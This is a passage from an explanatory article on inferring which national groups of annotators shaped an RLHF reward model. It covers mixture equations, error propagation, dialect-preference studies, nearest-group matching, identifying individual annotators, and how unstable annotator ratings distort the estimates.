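0.7a + 0.5b + 0.3c = 0.54

a + b + c = 1

The only solution is 50% from group A, 20% from group B and 30% from group C. Each additional group requires at least one more feature. A researcher with many features can look for the shares that best fit all of them.

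Extra features don't help if one group's preferences are a blend of the others'. Suppose group C chose British spelling 60% of the time instead of 30%, which would put it exactly halfway between groups A and B on both features. Replacing all of group C with equal numbers from A and B would then leave both pooled rates unchanged. National groups could easily be this hard to separate. Xiao found the Englishes of Hong Kong, Singapore and the Philippines very similar on the main dimension of register, and their speakers' preferences may be just as close.

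Small differences between groups also magnify errors. With two groups, the calculation is

share of group A = (pooled rate − group B's rate) / (group A's rate − group B's rate)

| Difference between the groups | Error in the share if the pooled rate is off by 1 point | Error if it is off by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 10 points | 10 points | 50 points |
| 4 points | 25 points | 125 points |

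Averaging over many features reduces random errors. If each feature separates the groups by 4 points and is measured with an independent error of about 1 point, the error in the estimated share falls from 25 points with one feature to 2.5 with 100. But averaging does not reduce an error that shifts every feature in the same direction. If a developer told all its annotators to prefer professional prose, every measure of formality could shift by several points, and the calculation would overestimate the share of annotators from the country where annotators most prefer formal prose.

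The starting model can cause a similar error, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept different leanings after identical training. AI feedback is easier to deal with because a researcher can treat a judging model such as GPT-4 as one more group in the equations and measure its preferences cheaply by having it judge the same pairs.

PRISM would be a good dataset for testing the whole method. Researchers could train reward models from the same starting model on known mixtures, such as 80% African and 20% European participants, then 50% of each, and check whether the equations return the right shares. They would have to estimate each group's preferences from people whose choices weren't in the training data. If the method failed on these known mixtures, there would be little reason to trust it on a commercial model.

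The prompts might also help to identify the mix of annotators. In PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues point out that a model tuned on pooled data can learn which preferences go with which kinds of prompt. A reward model might therefore favour formal answers more after a prompt in Nigerian English than after one in American English. The prompts would help less where annotators judged answers to customers' prompts, as many of InstructGPT's annotators did.

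### What people write and what they want to read

Dialect corpora can't supply the group preferences that the equations require. A corpus shows how often Nigerians write "it is", but not how often they choose an answer that contains it. Chooi used corpora instead because no measurements of annotators' preferences were available.

*DialectLLM* shows how far the two can diverge. The study used language models to rewrite an assistant's answers in six varieties of English, producing two versions of each answer. Both versions used local spelling and vocabulary. The user-style version also used grammar that linguists and native speakers considered typical of people in that country, while the assistant-style version kept only the grammar they thought suitable for an AI system. Three native speakers of each variety then compared 100 pairs.

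| Variety | Preferred assistant style | No preference | Preferred user style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Nigerian | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Philippine | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Australian | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Scottish | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Indian | 53% | 41% | 6% |

On average, they preferred the assistant-style answer in 80.65% of pairs and the user-style answer in 4.23%. They objected to user-style answers that used "youse", left out articles or added "like" as a filler. The linguists and native speakers who sorted the grammar had already judged up to 90% of a dialect's listed features unsuitable for an assistant.

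The instructions may have strengthened this preference. In a companion test, the researchers told participants that a model generally shouldn't use nonstandard constructions, and they describe this test's procedure as similar. The user-style answers were also short and full of dialect features, which can sound like a parody. A single Irish construction in an otherwise ordinary answer might have done better.

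An estimate that treats usage as preference could be badly wrong. Suppose a researcher assumes from a corpus that Nigerians would choose an answer with a certain Nigerian construction 80% of the time, when they would really choose it 10% of the time. The researcher also assumes, correctly, that everyone else would choose it 40% of the time. If half the pool is Nigerian, the pooled rate is 25%, and the formula gives a Nigerian share of −37.5%. A negative share would alert the researcher to the mistake, but less extreme numbers could produce a believable share that is also wrong.

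Spelling and vocabulary may be safer than grammar for this purpose. In the companion test, speakers praised answers that used the right local words, such as "dickey" for the boot of a car in Indian English. But the answers also differed in grammar, so the test doesn't show how much the words alone mattered.

### Looking for the most similar group

A researcher could ask which group's opinions a reward model's scores most resemble, instead of estimating shares. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven public reward models score every possible answer to multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models' scores were closest to the answers of people from the American South with less formal education.

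This doesn't mean such people trained them. The surveys covered only the United States, so the closest group would have been American even if every annotator had lived in Manila. The models also ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67, although they came from five different projects. If the order reflected each project's annotators, it should have varied more. The correlation for citizenship, the trait nearest to nationality, was only 0.05.

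The conversion into percentages could also favour some groups. If a reward model scores two opinions 0.2 points apart, the percentages are 55 and 45; if it scores them 2 points apart, they are 88 and 12. A reward model that barely distinguishes between opinions will therefore look most like a group whose members disagree with one another, whatever they believe. Elle found that the overall closeness of the match depended mainly on the reward model rather than on the demographic group.

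The most similar group can also change with the dataset. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares language models with human annotators on content moderation. When the researchers built the models' profiles from the same dataset as the annotators', Llama 3.2 1B most resembled men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural sphere, and a small Qwen model most resembled younger men from Arab cultures. With profiles built from other datasets, the closest match was consistently women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. A single nearest match is therefore very weak evidence about who trained a model.

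### Recognising one annotator

Individual annotators can be much easier to recognise than groups if a researcher has text the annotators wrote. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged how pairs of sentences were related and explained each judgment in writing. From one judgment and its explanation, the best classifier identified the annotator 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers averaged 50 judgments and explanations by the same person, accuracy rose to 96.4%. Averaging cancels out the subject matter and leaves the person's habits, such as writing long explanations or often using words like "might".

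A pooled reward model lacks the data this method needs, because annotators who only choose between answers leave no prose, and the model doesn't show which 50 choices came from the same person. Telling four people apart is also far easier than finding one among thousands. The method would be more useful to a company or an auditor with the original files, for example to check whether the person using an account is the one who registered it.

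### Choices that change from one day to the next

All these methods assume that people have fairly steady preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many recorded choices don't reflect such preferences. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 19.9% of these, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

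They also report that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own similar pairs. This figure is much higher because it weights every annotator equally, including those with only one or two such pairs. Both figures may overstate the problem for preference data, which record only which answer won, because a rating can move by 15 points without changing the winner.

People's general wishes seem steadier than their ratings. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 statements about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. But when the same people rated and then ranked four models in one sitting, their top-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time.

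Unstable choices would distort the estimated shares. Suppose two carefully measured groups choose the formal answer 80% and 40% of the time, but the company's hurried annotators clicked at random in 30% of comparisons. A pool made up only of the first group would then choose the formal answer 71% of the time, and the formula would put that group's share at only 78%. Measuring the groups under equally hurried conditions would remove this error, but it would also shrink the difference between them from 40 points to 28, so every other error would have a larger effect on the estimated shares.

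Real inconsistency differs somewhat from random clicking. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. But demographics explained little or none of the inconsistency. If the same is true of commercial annotators, unstable choices should blur every group's preferences by a similar amount, and a company could measure the effect by giving its annotators some comparisons twice.
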